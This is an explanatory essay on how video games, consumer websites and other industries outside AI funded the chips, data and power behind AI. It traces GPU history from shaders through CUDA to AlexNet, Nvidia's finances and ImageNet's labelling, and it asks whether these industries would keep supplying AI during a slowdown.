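# How industries outside AI build its chips, data and power, and whether they would do so through a slowdown

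## How inputs to AI can grow while AI research does not

Developing artificial intelligence takes chips, data and electricity, and people with other goals first built up much of the supply of all three. Video game players funded the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once, years before anyone trained a large AI model on one. People who wrote encyclopedia articles, posted photographs and argued in forums produced the text and images that models now learn from. Cryptocurrency miners secured the right to draw large amounts of power at sites that AI companies now rent.

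AI inputs are the things AI development consumes, such as chips, data and power. An adjacent industry is one that produces or pays for an AI input to serve customers who are not buying AI. If adjacent industries built up these inputs once while AI researchers were doing other things, they might do it again during a future slowdown, and AI development would then restart with far more inputs than it had when it stopped. But they might not, because AI companies have since become very large customers themselves.

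### What each input does

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Chips do the arithmetic, which is nearly all multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, so chips that do many simple calculations at once suit the job. Data supplies the examples. Electricity runs the chips and cools them. A grid connection, meaning the approval and equipment to draw a given amount of power at a site, is often harder to get than the energy itself.

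In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion word fragments, using up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At 700 watts each, those chips alone could draw about 11 megawatts.

Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips, though each copy needs far less hardware than training did. A reader commenting under AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post about what happens when restrictions on training end, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run it on about eight. But a popular service runs a great many copies at once. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. His scenario assumes that half goes to capability research,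 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. With a split like that, an AI company could be a big buyer of chips for reasons other than training.

Better algorithms are another important input. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check each other's compliance with limits on AI, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. But AI researchers produce most of these improvements themselves, so no outside industry would keep them coming if the researchers stopped.

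### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of available inputs that AI development has not yet used, and that could let AI advance quickly once they are used. The idea grew out of an argument about hardware. Several well-known computer scientists had predicted human-level AI by extrapolating chip progress. They expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and the software to follow within about twenty years. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the software did not follow.

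In the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that computing hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. So perhaps the slow part is finding the right ideas, which are rare and do not come much faster when more people look for them. In that case, hardware keeps improving past what a human-level AI needs, and when someone finds the right software, there is enough spare computing power to run it very fast or in many copies immediately. If hardware is the slow part, the first such system will use about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and the supply of new hardware will limit growth from then on. Sandberg concluded that if AI arrives late, it will probably arrive abruptly.

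Others picked the idea up quickly. *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, saying that for every year AI remains unsolved "the hardware marches to the beat of Moore's Law" (the decades-long trend of fitting more and more transistors on a chip). Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider audience and extended it from hardware to data. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and that a capable AI could improve itself very fast by reading what was already on the internet.

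A participant in the same reading group objected to that last example, asking why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. The objection turned out to be right for language models, which learned by reading the web. Text that developers have already trained on may still be valuable, but it is no longer an overhang.

People have since used the word for several things. *taboo compute overhang* reports the answers friends gave when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. It calls this definition useless, because how much hardware is enough depends on how good the methods are, and suggests instead that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. This is close to how most people in debates over pausing AI now use the term, but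 it leaves out data and power and does not distinguish between two ways that unused computing power can build up.

One way the inputs to AI can grow without AI research is for hardware to get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the growth in price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, at about 1.3 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to reach a given score on AI tests, uses an estimate that the hardware cost of a fixed level of performance falls by 30 percent a year, which means a dollar buys a little over 1.4 times as much each year. By comparison, Gan cites an estimate that the computation used to train models has grown about fourfold a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every six months. Cheaper chips can account for only a small part of that growth, and developers also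 spent much more money.

The other way is through redirectable capacity, meaning chips, factories or sites that now serve another purpose but could be used for AI development. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang entirely in these terms, as a situation in which people could divert large quantities of existing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software was ready.

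During a slowdown, either of these can continue without the other. Price-performance improves only if someone keeps paying engineers to design new chips and factories to make them. Redirectable capacity needs no technical progress, but its owners have to be willing to give it up, and the equipment has to suit the new job. A gaming GPU can train an AI model. A Bitcoin-mining chip can only mine Bitcoin, although the mine's grid connection can supply any tenant. Data fits neither description well, because it accumulates as people use websites, and training on a copy of a web page leaves the original available to readers.

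### When the inputs actually grew

The funding collapses known as AI winters came in the 1970s and from around 1987 to 1993. These dates do not fit a history in which gamers and web users built up AI's inputs while research stalled, and the field used them once it recovered. In the first winter, the British government cut its support after a harsh 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the US military's research agency, DARPA, cut back too. The second followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists.

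The programmable GPU and the large web came later, from about 1999 to 2012. Nvidia released the first chip it marketed as a GPU in 1999, and Wikipedia, Facebook and YouTube all opened between 2001 and 2005. AI was not short of money in those years. DARPA ran prize races for driverless cars, and internet companies used machine learning to rank search results and filter spam. But neural networks had gone out of favour with most machine-learning researchers, and remained so until 2012, when one called AlexNet, trained on two gaming GPUs, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

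The best historical example of an overhang arose because researchers neglected a method that could have used the new inputs, while other AI research continued. That is close to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind, with ideas as the bottleneck, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a government stopped AI training or investors stopped paying for it.

The collapse of the market for Lisp machines in 1987, during the second winter, bears on this more directly. These computers were designed around the programming language that most American AI researchers used, and several companies sold them during the expert-systems boom. They lost their market when general-purpose workstations and desktop computers became good enough to do the same work for less. Engineers, scientists and offices were buying those machines in large numbers and paying for their improvement, while Lisp machines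 had few customers outside AI.

### Three kinds of slowdown

AI could slow down in several ways, with very different effects on the people who make its inputs.

In a capability plateau, models stop improving much but people keep paying to use them. Demand for chips could then keep rising for years, because so much possible use has not happened yet. Tom Reed summarises an interview in which a supporter of slowing AI down says that society is far from having fully adopted current models, which leaves what he calls a "product overhang". Falling costs make this demand harder to predict. *The Price of Progress* found that on a mathematics contest used as an AI test, a model costing ten cents to run could match what a one-dollar model had managed about three months before. Cheaper answers need fewer chips each, but people also ask for more of them, and either effect could be larger. The plateau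 would end when somebody found a better method.

In a training pause, law or agreement stops the largest training runs while existing models stay in use. Gan examines a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project to halt work on improving the most advanced models and devote all computing power to serving customers. He adds a variant that would move the computing power used for research to safety work. Under either, the chips stay in use and AI companies still have customers to pay for them.

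Whether it would keep buying more chips at the old rate is another matter. Gan's model takes this for granted: in his scenario computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does with it, so a company coming out of a year's pause has four times as much as it had going in. He lists the assumption among the limits of his analysis. There is some reason to doubt it, because much of the money for chips comes from investors who expect better models. AI Impacts points out that progress in AI brings in revenue and investment, which in turn pay for more progress, and a pause would weaken that loop. (How far developers would catch up after a pause is disputed, and AI Impacts itself puts the answer somewhere between completely and not at all.)

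In an investment slump, spending on AI falls, including spending on running existing models. Of the three slowdowns, this one most resembles the AI winters, and it is the only one in which AI stops supporting its own suppliers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect research to slow along with the purchases. The paper measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, and it assumes that new algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. In the paper's illustrative forecast, slower growth in computing power delays agents that can do month-long tasks by about four years. The paper acknowledges that the assumption about experiments is contestable, since it rules out AI that speeds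 up its own development through better software alone. If the assumption is roughly right, a slump leaves an overhang only to the extent that somebody other than AI companies keeps paying for the inputs.

Unlike in a slump, AI services would keep buying chips during a plateau or a pause, so chipmakers could keep improving their products even if gamers and cryptocurrency miners stopped buying. In a slump, chipmakers would depend on their other customers, and how much improvement those customers could support would depend on AI's share of the market beforehand. If AI accounts for a few percent of an input's sales, a slump will hardly affect its suppliers, but if AI accounts for most of those sales, the suppliers could lose most of their business, as the companies that made Lisp machines did.

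The question for chips, data and power is therefore how much of each market AI accounts for. When Nvidia's first GPU went on sale in 1999, almost none of the demand for it came from AI.

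## Video games and the graphics processor

Drawing a three-dimensional scene takes a very large number of small multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. Running a neural network takes the same kind of arithmetic. The engineers who designed the first graphics cards were not particularly interested in this similarity, and for years neither were most AI researchers.

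A game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. To show the object from where the player is standing, the computer multiplies the position of every corner by a matrix, here a table of four rows and four columns that describes the player's position and line of sight. Before a final adjustment for perspective, the new horizontal position of a corner is

x′ = ax + by + cz + d

where x, y and z are its old coordinates and a, b, c and d are one row of the matrix. The computer then works out a colour for every pixel. In the simplest kind of lighting, the brightness of a surface is again a sum of products, which compares the direction the surface faces with the direction of the light. A screen of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, redrawn 60 times a second, needs about 115 million pixel colours every second. No pixel has to wait for its neighbour, so a chip with a hundred small processors can colour a hundred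 pixels at once.

An artificial neuron computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are weights (most of the parameters that training adjusts), b is one more parameter, and f is a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A layer of a thousand neurons looking at a hundred images needs 100,000 of these sums, and again none of them has to wait for another. Programmers write the whole layer as one matrix multiplied by another. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and that is mostly matrix multiplication too.

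A computer's main processor, the CPU, is poorly suited to this work. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) explains that a CPU core uses much of its circuitry to keep data nearby and to control the order of instructions. A GPU devotes far more of its transistors to arithmetic, but handles only some kinds of instruction and memory access well.

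Nobody could have trained a useful neural network on a graphics card from the 1990s. The cards stored numbers with too little precision, and programmers could use them only to draw images. Game developers wanted cards that were more precise and more programmable, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### From fixed circuits to CUDA

The first 3D cards that players bought in large numbers, such as 3dfx's Voodoo of 1996, had circuits only for filling triangles with stretched and shaded pieces of picture. Games like *Quake* looked better and ran faster with one of these cards. The CPU still did the matrix multiplication for the triangles' corners until 1999, when Nvidia's GeForce 256 moved that work onto the card and let games build characters from more triangles. Programmers could set options on these circuits but could not give them new instructions.

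In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let developers write shaders, short programs that the card runs once for each corner of a shape or each pixel. Developers used shaders for effects that fixed circuits could not produce, such as the rippling, reflective water in *Morrowind* (2002). The first pixel shaders held only about a dozen instructions and used low-precision numbers. Higher precision seemed to have little use because a screen shows only 256 levels of each primary colour.

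Lighting was one reason for graphics chips to adopt floating point. A sunlit window can be thousands of times brighter than the far corner of the same room, and a scale with 256 steps cannot represent both. In 2002 ATI, Nvidia's main rival, released the Radeon 9700 Pro, which calculated pixel colours in floating point. This format stores a number as a string of digits and an exponent, like scientific notation, so it can represent very large and very small values. Developers used it for high dynamic range lighting, which *Far Cry* gained in a 2004 update for owners of Nvidia's newest cards. Neural networks need a similar format for their weights.

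Graphics cards of this period had one set of processors for the corners of triangles and another for pixels. A scene full of tiny triangles kept the first set busy while the second sat idle, and a scene with a few large surfaces did the reverse. According to GfxSpeak's *2007*, a trade-press account of these years, Microsoft's DirectX 10 graphics standard unified the programming rules for the two sets, which allowed a single pool of processors to do both jobs. Nvidia's G80 chip, which went on sale in GeForce 8800 cards in November 2006, had 128 identical processors. Games could use more of the chip this way, and the chip was now close to a general parallel computer.

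Nvidia also added features that games of the time did not need. One was a small, fast memory through which a group of processors could exchange results. Another was CUDA, software that lets people program the GPU in a version of C, a widely used language. Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it to the public in 2007. Until then, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), the only way to program a GPU was to express the problem as a set of drawing operations.

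Game features justified the spending on each hardware step up to the unified chip, but CUDA was Nvidia's bet on other customers. ATI had made a similar bet six weeks earlier. GfxSpeak reports that ATI launched its plan with a financial risk simulation that ran 16 times faster on a GPU and an oil and gas survey that ran 20 times faster. Both firms hoped to sell to banks, oil companies and scientists.

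### Neural networks on gaming cards

A few researchers ran neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA existed. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a Radeon 9700 Pro to run a network that finds text in images. They stored the network's weights in one texture, the kind of image a game stretches over a wall, and the inputs in another. They then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel, a shader multiplied a row of the first texture by a column of the second and added up the products. The finished image contained the output of an entire layer.

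This ran about 20 times faster than the CPU alone. Packing data into textures took nearly nine-tenths of the remaining time, and the card did the arithmetic in the rest. But Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network, not to train one, and training turned out to be more demanding.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), used about twenty different shaders to train a two-layer network to read handwritten digits on each of two gaming cards. The ATI Radeon X800 was up to seven times faster than their CPU program, but the network it produced made about twice as many errors. Training repeatedly changes each weight by tiny amounts, and the X800's 24-bit numbers, though precise enough for colouring pixels, lost changes smaller than roughly one part in 100,000 to rounding. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra, which used 32-bit numbers, matched the CPU's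 accuracy and ran up to 3.3 times faster.

Even that number overstates the GPU's advantage. Intel's mathematics library made the same CPU 2.2 times faster on the largest network, so the GPU was about 50 percent faster than well-written CPU code. On the smallest network, the CPU was faster.

Steinkraus and colleagues had a commercial argument for using graphics cards that has held up better than their speed measurements. Using dedicated hardware for machine learning, they wrote, "most often ends up in disaster", because it is expensive, unreliable, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of them had been through several such failures. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and a faster one that ran the same code would arrive before long (the most recent upgrade had doubled their speed). In effect, they were relying on gamers' purchases to fund the development of faster hardware.

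They had also considered support vector machines, decision trees and other methods that were more popular than neural networks, but rejected them because those methods need to fetch too much data from memory. Neural networks suited the card, which makes this an early example of what the researcher Sara Hooker later called the "hardware lottery".

Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft Research then turned to convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights across an image and so need far more arithmetic per weight. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, reported that a GPU version written with pixel shaders was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than ordinary CPU code on character recognition. Rearranging the calculation as one large matrix product made the CPU version 2.4 to 3.0 times faster, so the GPU was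 again only modestly faster than carefully written CPU code.

The gap widened a great deal after CUDA. Raina and colleagues used a GeForce GTX 280, a 2008 gaming card with 240 processors, to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled images one layer at a time. The card was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU running optimised software, with the largest gains on the largest networks. For a network with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. Most published deep belief networks had between one and four million parameters, but the card could train one with 100 million in about a day, down from several weeks.

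They got there partly by working around the slow transfer of data between the computer's main memory and the GPU. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the GPU spent only 0.5 percent of the time calculating, and the rest went to moving the numbers in and out. So they kept all the parameters on the GPU throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to show that the ordinary training procedure from the 1980s worked if it ran for long enough. They trained plain networks of up to nine hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. To get more examples, they rotated, stretched and warped the images in new ways on each pass. The best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 percent. The previous record, 0.39 percent, had needed more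 elaborate methods.

That network trained for 114.5 hours on a GPU, which ran the core calculations about 40 times faster than the CPU. The same run on a CPU would have taken around six months, and few people would have started it. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

MNIST was small and nearly solved, however, so a gain of four digits in 10,000 persuaded few people. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton took on a much harder test, with 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand categories. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Programs in that year's contest were scored on how often their five best guesses left out the right label. The team's entry, which combined several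 such networks, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

The network was too large for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the neurons on each of two cards and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. This worked because the cards could read each other's memory directly, a feature more useful to scientists than to gamers. The split network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network half as wide on a single card.

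By 2012 Nvidia had sold many millions of cards that could run CUDA, and almost none of them had ever trained a neural network. These cards were in one sense an enormous overhang, but they did not help Krizhevsky and colleagues, because nobody yet had a good way to train one network across thousands of scattered machines. The performance of a single new card therefore mattered more than the number already sold. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the main limits on the size of their network were the memory on current GPUs and how long they were willing to wait for training, and that they expected better results from faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

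### Who paid for the chips

Nvidia owns no chip factories and pays other companies to make the chips it designs. Its largest expenses are therefore buying finished chips and paying the engineers who design them. Its annual reports list both expenses, along with sales for each kind of product. Its financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2008 is mostly calendar 2007. Nvidia's *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008) covers the three years around the launch of CUDA.

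| | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2007 | Fiscal 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $2.38 billion | $3.07 billion | $4.10 billion |
| GeForce GPUs for PCs | $1.41 billion | $1.71 billion | $2.52 billion |
| Professional graphics, later also Tesla | $376 million | $455 million | $588 million |
| Motherboard chips | $352 million | $662 million | $710 million |
| Consoles, phones and other devices | $230 million | $233 million | $251 million |
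| Research and development | $357 million | $554 million | $692 million |
| Gross margin | 38.3% | 42.4% | 45.6% |

(Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the chips themselves. The segments add up to slightly less than the total because Nvidia also sold some components.)

Nvidia created the Tesla product line for scientific and industrial computing and began shipping it in the second half of 2007. It counted Tesla within its professional segment, which brought in $588 million that year, mostly from Quadro graphics cards for engineers, designers and film studios. Tesla's share was probably small. Nvidia spent $692 million on research and development that year, so even if Tesla had earned the segment's entire revenue and its chips had cost nothing to make, it could not have covered that spending.

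The Tesla, Quadro and GeForce cards of that generation shared one basic design, so scientific buyers could get a chip that their own purchases would not have funded. Professional buyers paid more for it. The G80 chip went into both the GeForce 8800 GTX, at about $600, and the Quadro FX 5600, at about $3,000.

Games were probably the main reason for the expensive, fast end of Nvidia's range, which was the end that mattered for neural networks. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2009) promoted the GTX 280, the card that Raina and Cireşan used, as having 50 percent more gaming performance than the best card of the previous generation. Nvidia's smallest segment also earned some money from games, because Sony paid royalties for the graphics in the PlayStation 3. But not everyone who ended up with a GeForce played games, and Nvidia, which sold mostly to computer and card manufacturers, did not report how many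 did. Some people wanted one for editing photographs or watching high-definition films, and some just bought a laptop that had one inside.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since said that CUDA weighed heavily on the company's margins in these years, when the general-purpose features had few buyers. The timing seems to fit his account. Gross margin was 45.6 percent in fiscal 2008. It fell to 35.1 percent over the first nine months of fiscal 2009 and 31.5 percent over the same months of fiscal 2010, based on figures in Nvidia (2010). The company had a net loss of $30 million in fiscal 2009 and $68 million in fiscal 2010.

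But CUDA is a poor explanation for most of the fall. Nvidia reported that the GeForce 8 chips, the first to support CUDA, generally had higher margins than the chips they replaced. They are the main reason the margin rose in fiscal 2008. Nvidia then took a $196 million charge to repair and replace laptop chips with weak packaging (TechPowerUp, 2008). Without that charge, the margin for those nine months of fiscal 2009 would have been about 41.7 percent. The remaining gap is worth about $114 million. A price war must account for part of it, since ATI's new owner, AMD, launched a strong competitor at $299 in June 2008 and Nvidia soon cut the GTX 280 from $649 to $499.

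The financial crisis came next. Nvidia's revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2009 was 60 percent lower than a year earlier, according to TechPowerUp (2009), and in the following year a new manufacturing process yielded too few working chips. The cost of CUDA could be sizeable, particularly if one includes the engineers' time, but it is not visible in the margin and Nvidia did not report it separately.

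Research spending is better evidence, though also imperfect. It nearly doubled between fiscal 2006 and 2008, but $64 million of the increase came from a change in accounting rules for stock options, and many of the new engineers worked on phone chips and other products. Spending during the sales slump is more informative. In the first nine months of fiscal 2010, Nvidia's revenue was 20 percent lower than a year earlier, but its research spending was 8 percent higher, at $693 million, including a one-time charge for buying back employees' stock options. Nvidia's *Q3'11 Form 10Q* (2010) records that research spending fell to $633 million over the same months of the next year, which was still close to the level before the crisis.

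CUDA's outside users were growing in number but were not yet much of a market, and neural networks were a minor use among them. In early 2009 Nvidia counted over 25,000 developers and more than 100 universities that taught CUDA programming. It listed Chevron, Motorola and the food company General Mills among its Tesla customers, and its examples of CUDA's uses included molecular simulation, medical imaging and pricing financial derivatives. By early 2012, Nvidia GPUs were in 35 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, three times as many as a year before, according to Nvidia's letter to shareholders.

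By fiscal 2013, the year of AlexNet, Nvidia had recovered to about $4.3 billion in revenue, a gross margin of about 52 percent and over $1.1 billion in research spending. Some of the improvement in margin came from licence payments by Intel, which had agreed in 2011 to pay $1.5 billion in instalments to settle a dispute. These years are the best available example of GPU development with practically no money from AI. Revenue of three to four billion dollars a year paid for a new generation of chips about every two years, through a severe recession.

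### Public money and the ideas behind the GPU

Another account of the GPU's origins gives gamers a role only later. In *The Origins of GPU Computing*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, Dally and Hanrahan argue that government-funded university research on parallel computing, stream processing, programmable GPUs and languages for writing shaders led directly to GPU computing.

Stream processing is the most important of these for AI. A programmer writes one small function, and the chip applies it to every item in a long sequence while keeping the data close to the arithmetic circuits. William Dally's group at Stanford University built a stream processor around 2000 with US military research funding. Computer Graphics World's *The Evolution of the GPU* credits the group with showing that the approach suited tasks such as wireless signal processing, encryption and video as well as 3D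 graphics, and with inspiring later designs, including ATI's GPUs.

Pat Hanrahan's students at Stanford brought the idea to gaming cards. One of them, Ian Buck, developed Brook, a language that let scientists treat a GPU as a stream processor without pretending to draw anything. The Next Platform describes a small group that had trouble growing, because hardly anyone knew both computer graphics and a subject like molecular dynamics. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004, and Brook became the forerunner of CUDA. (He is also the Buck in Steinkraus, Buck and Simard.)

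The link between public research and the GPU goes back further. Around 1980 James Clark, also at Stanford with military funding, designed a chip to do the matrix multiplication for the corners of triangles. He founded the workstation company Silicon Graphics to sell it. Much later, a Swiss government innovation agency supported the work of Cireşan and colleagues.

Dally and Hanrahan are not neutral. Their article appeared in a 2025 special issue of *Communications of the ACM* that makes the case for federal research funding, and the research they credit includes their own. But Dally is also Nvidia's chief scientist, which gives him some reason to emphasise what the company did for itself. The central facts, such as where Buck worked before Nvidia and what he worked on there, are not in dispute.

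Both accounts can be right, because they are about different costs. A research group like the one that made Brook consists of a professor and some students. Developing a finished GPU takes hundreds of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars, as Nvidia told its shareholders when it introduced its 2010 generation. Customers then have to order enough chips to bring the price of each down to a few hundred dollars, and the whole process has to be repeated two years later. Public grants paid for the research, but no research agency was going to pay for the rest.

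In 2004 Dally co-founded Stream Processors, which made chips on the Stanford model for video conferencing, surveillance cameras and office printers rather than games. It closed in 2009 despite having some of the best people in the field. One failed company is weak evidence, especially in a recession, but its failure is what one would expect if the ideas needed a large market to succeed.

Scientists also had some influence on the chips' design. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) describe how, after scientists began using GPUs, designers added hardware to make the chips easier to program, protect against errors and perform double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about twice as many digits as single precision. AlexNet benefited from the easier programming but did not need double precision. Gaming sales paid for all of these features before scientific sales could.

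### Neural networks without games

If 3D games had never become popular, the nearest substitute for running neural networks would have been a large number of ordinary processors. In *Building high level features* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network at Google on frames from YouTube videos without GPUs. The network ran on 16,000 processor cores, as Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* reported at the time, and went well beyond previous results. AlexNet appeared the same year, so a rich company could evidently train large networks without GPUs by then.

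The Google system was expensive, using about a thousand machines for three days. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes researchers as choosing between scaling out, with more machines, and scaling up, with GPUs that each do more arithmetic. In 2013 a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng, who had worked on the Google project, trained a network of similar size in a few days on three machines with GPUs.

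Professional graphics is another candidate. Engineers and film studios bought workstations with 3D hardware before gaming cards existed, and they would have kept buying them. Nvidia's professional segment brought in $588 million in fiscal 2008, which could have supported some chip development, though at a slower pace and with cards priced more like the $3,000 Quadro. Chips built specially for neural networks look less likely. Oh and Jung found the customisable chips that some researchers used for this purpose expensive and laborious, and Steinkraus and colleagues had seen such projects fail repeatedly. So few people trained neural networks that there was almost no market for these chips.

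The length of the delay depends on assumptions about CPUs. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, ordinary processors would have needed five to eight years to make up a 40-fold disadvantage. The delay might have been longer, since Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that individual processors had already stopped getting much faster because of the power they consumed. Better software and clusters of machines would have shortened it. The 40-fold figure comes from a comparison with a single desktop processor.

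Whatever its exact length, the delay would have been longer for some researchers than for others. Google had a thousand machines to spare in 2012, while Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students in Toronto using two cards that cost a little over $500 each.

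## Consumer websites and training data

Krizhevsky and colleagues could train AlexNet on two graphics cards only because they also had 1.2 million labelled photographs. Most of these came from the web, where people had posted them for friends, customers or fellow hobbyists. Much of the text later used to train language models had similar origins, and for a long time nobody in AI paid the people who had posted it.

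Someone who uploads a picture captioned "our new whippet" wants friends to see a dog. But the caption also pairs an image with a word for what it shows, which is what an image-recognition program needs. Forum users who answer a stranger's question and then vote on the answers produce explanations along with a rough measure of their quality. Many websites store all this for free because visitors look at advertisements. In 2012 Facebook had about a billion users and $5.1 billion in revenue, 84 percent of it from advertising, so it could afford to spend up to five dollars a year on each user. (Wikipedia, which runs on donations, is a big exception.)

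A crawler then makes the copy. This program starts from a list of web addresses, downloads each page and adds any new links to the list. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s. Text takes up little space. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) estimates that the average web page holds about 7,000 bytes of it, so a one-terabyte drive, which costs a few tens of dollars, could store the text of about 140 million pages.

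Crawlers cannot reach most Facebook posts or any private messages, because these are behind a login. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens in total, and messaging apps about the same. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read, averaging about 0.8 of an English word.) That is probably more than all the pages in Google's index. Advertising revenue has therefore paid to store a great deal of writing that only the platforms' owners could use.

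### ImageNet

In the late 2000s, the carefully labelled image collections researchers used were small. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton University wanted one that covered most of the things English has a noun for. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the group built it.

They took their list of things from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning. Its roughly 80,000 noun categories form a hierarchy, so a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog and, further up, a kind of mammal. WordNet also separates the senses of a word, so cranes that fly and cranes that lift are in separate categories.

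For each category, the group sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the group created more queries. They added words from higher up the hierarchy, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Only about one search result in ten was correct. To find the correct ones, the group paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for small sums. Each worker saw a set of candidate images, a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the images that contained the object. Workers often disagreed about the harder categories, so the group had at least ten of them vote on every image in an initial sample from each category, to learn how reliable a smaller number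 of votes would be. An image with two votes in favour and none against had a 97 percent chance of showing a cat, but only an 83 percent chance of showing a Burmese cat. The group then collected votes on each remaining image until its confidence in the result was high enough.

| Stage | Count in 2009 |
| --- | --- |
| Noun categories in WordNet | about 80,000 |
| Categories covered so far | 5,247 |
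| Candidate images per category, without duplicates | over 10,000 on average |
| Candidate images in total, from the two rows above | over 50 million |
| Images kept | 3.2 million, or about 600 per category |

In a check of 80 categories, an average of 99.7 percent of the images were labeled correctly. But workers could only accept or reject each label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that workers were not given similar categories to choose from, which makes it easy to miss a mix-up between two breeds of dog.

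ImageNet eventually grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet MPEG-7 Visual Descriptors* (2017). By April 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries had sorted through more than 160 million candidate images. A person can judge at most about two images a second, so looking at each candidate once would take one worker two and a half years without sleep.

Researchers therefore bought the labels specifically for AI, rather than getting them as a by-product. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, classes this labelling as "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined for the paid human labour hidden behind automated systems. The photographs were free, though producing them would have cost far more than labelling them. A university group could afford to pay people to label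 pictures, but not to send photographers out to find 21,841 kinds of thing.

### Common Crawl, Reddit and GPT-3

Most of the text had no labels and needed none, because the model was trained to predict the next word, which is already on the page. The main problem was picking out the pages worth training on.

The largest public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 so that people outside the search companies would have a copy of the web. It has published regular crawls since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.74 billion page captures per crawl since 2019. A typical crawl takes about two weeks. Only 58 percent of the captures contain at least 500 characters of main text. Elbaz's family foundation paid for nearly all of Common Crawl's work until 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic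 gave $250,000 each.

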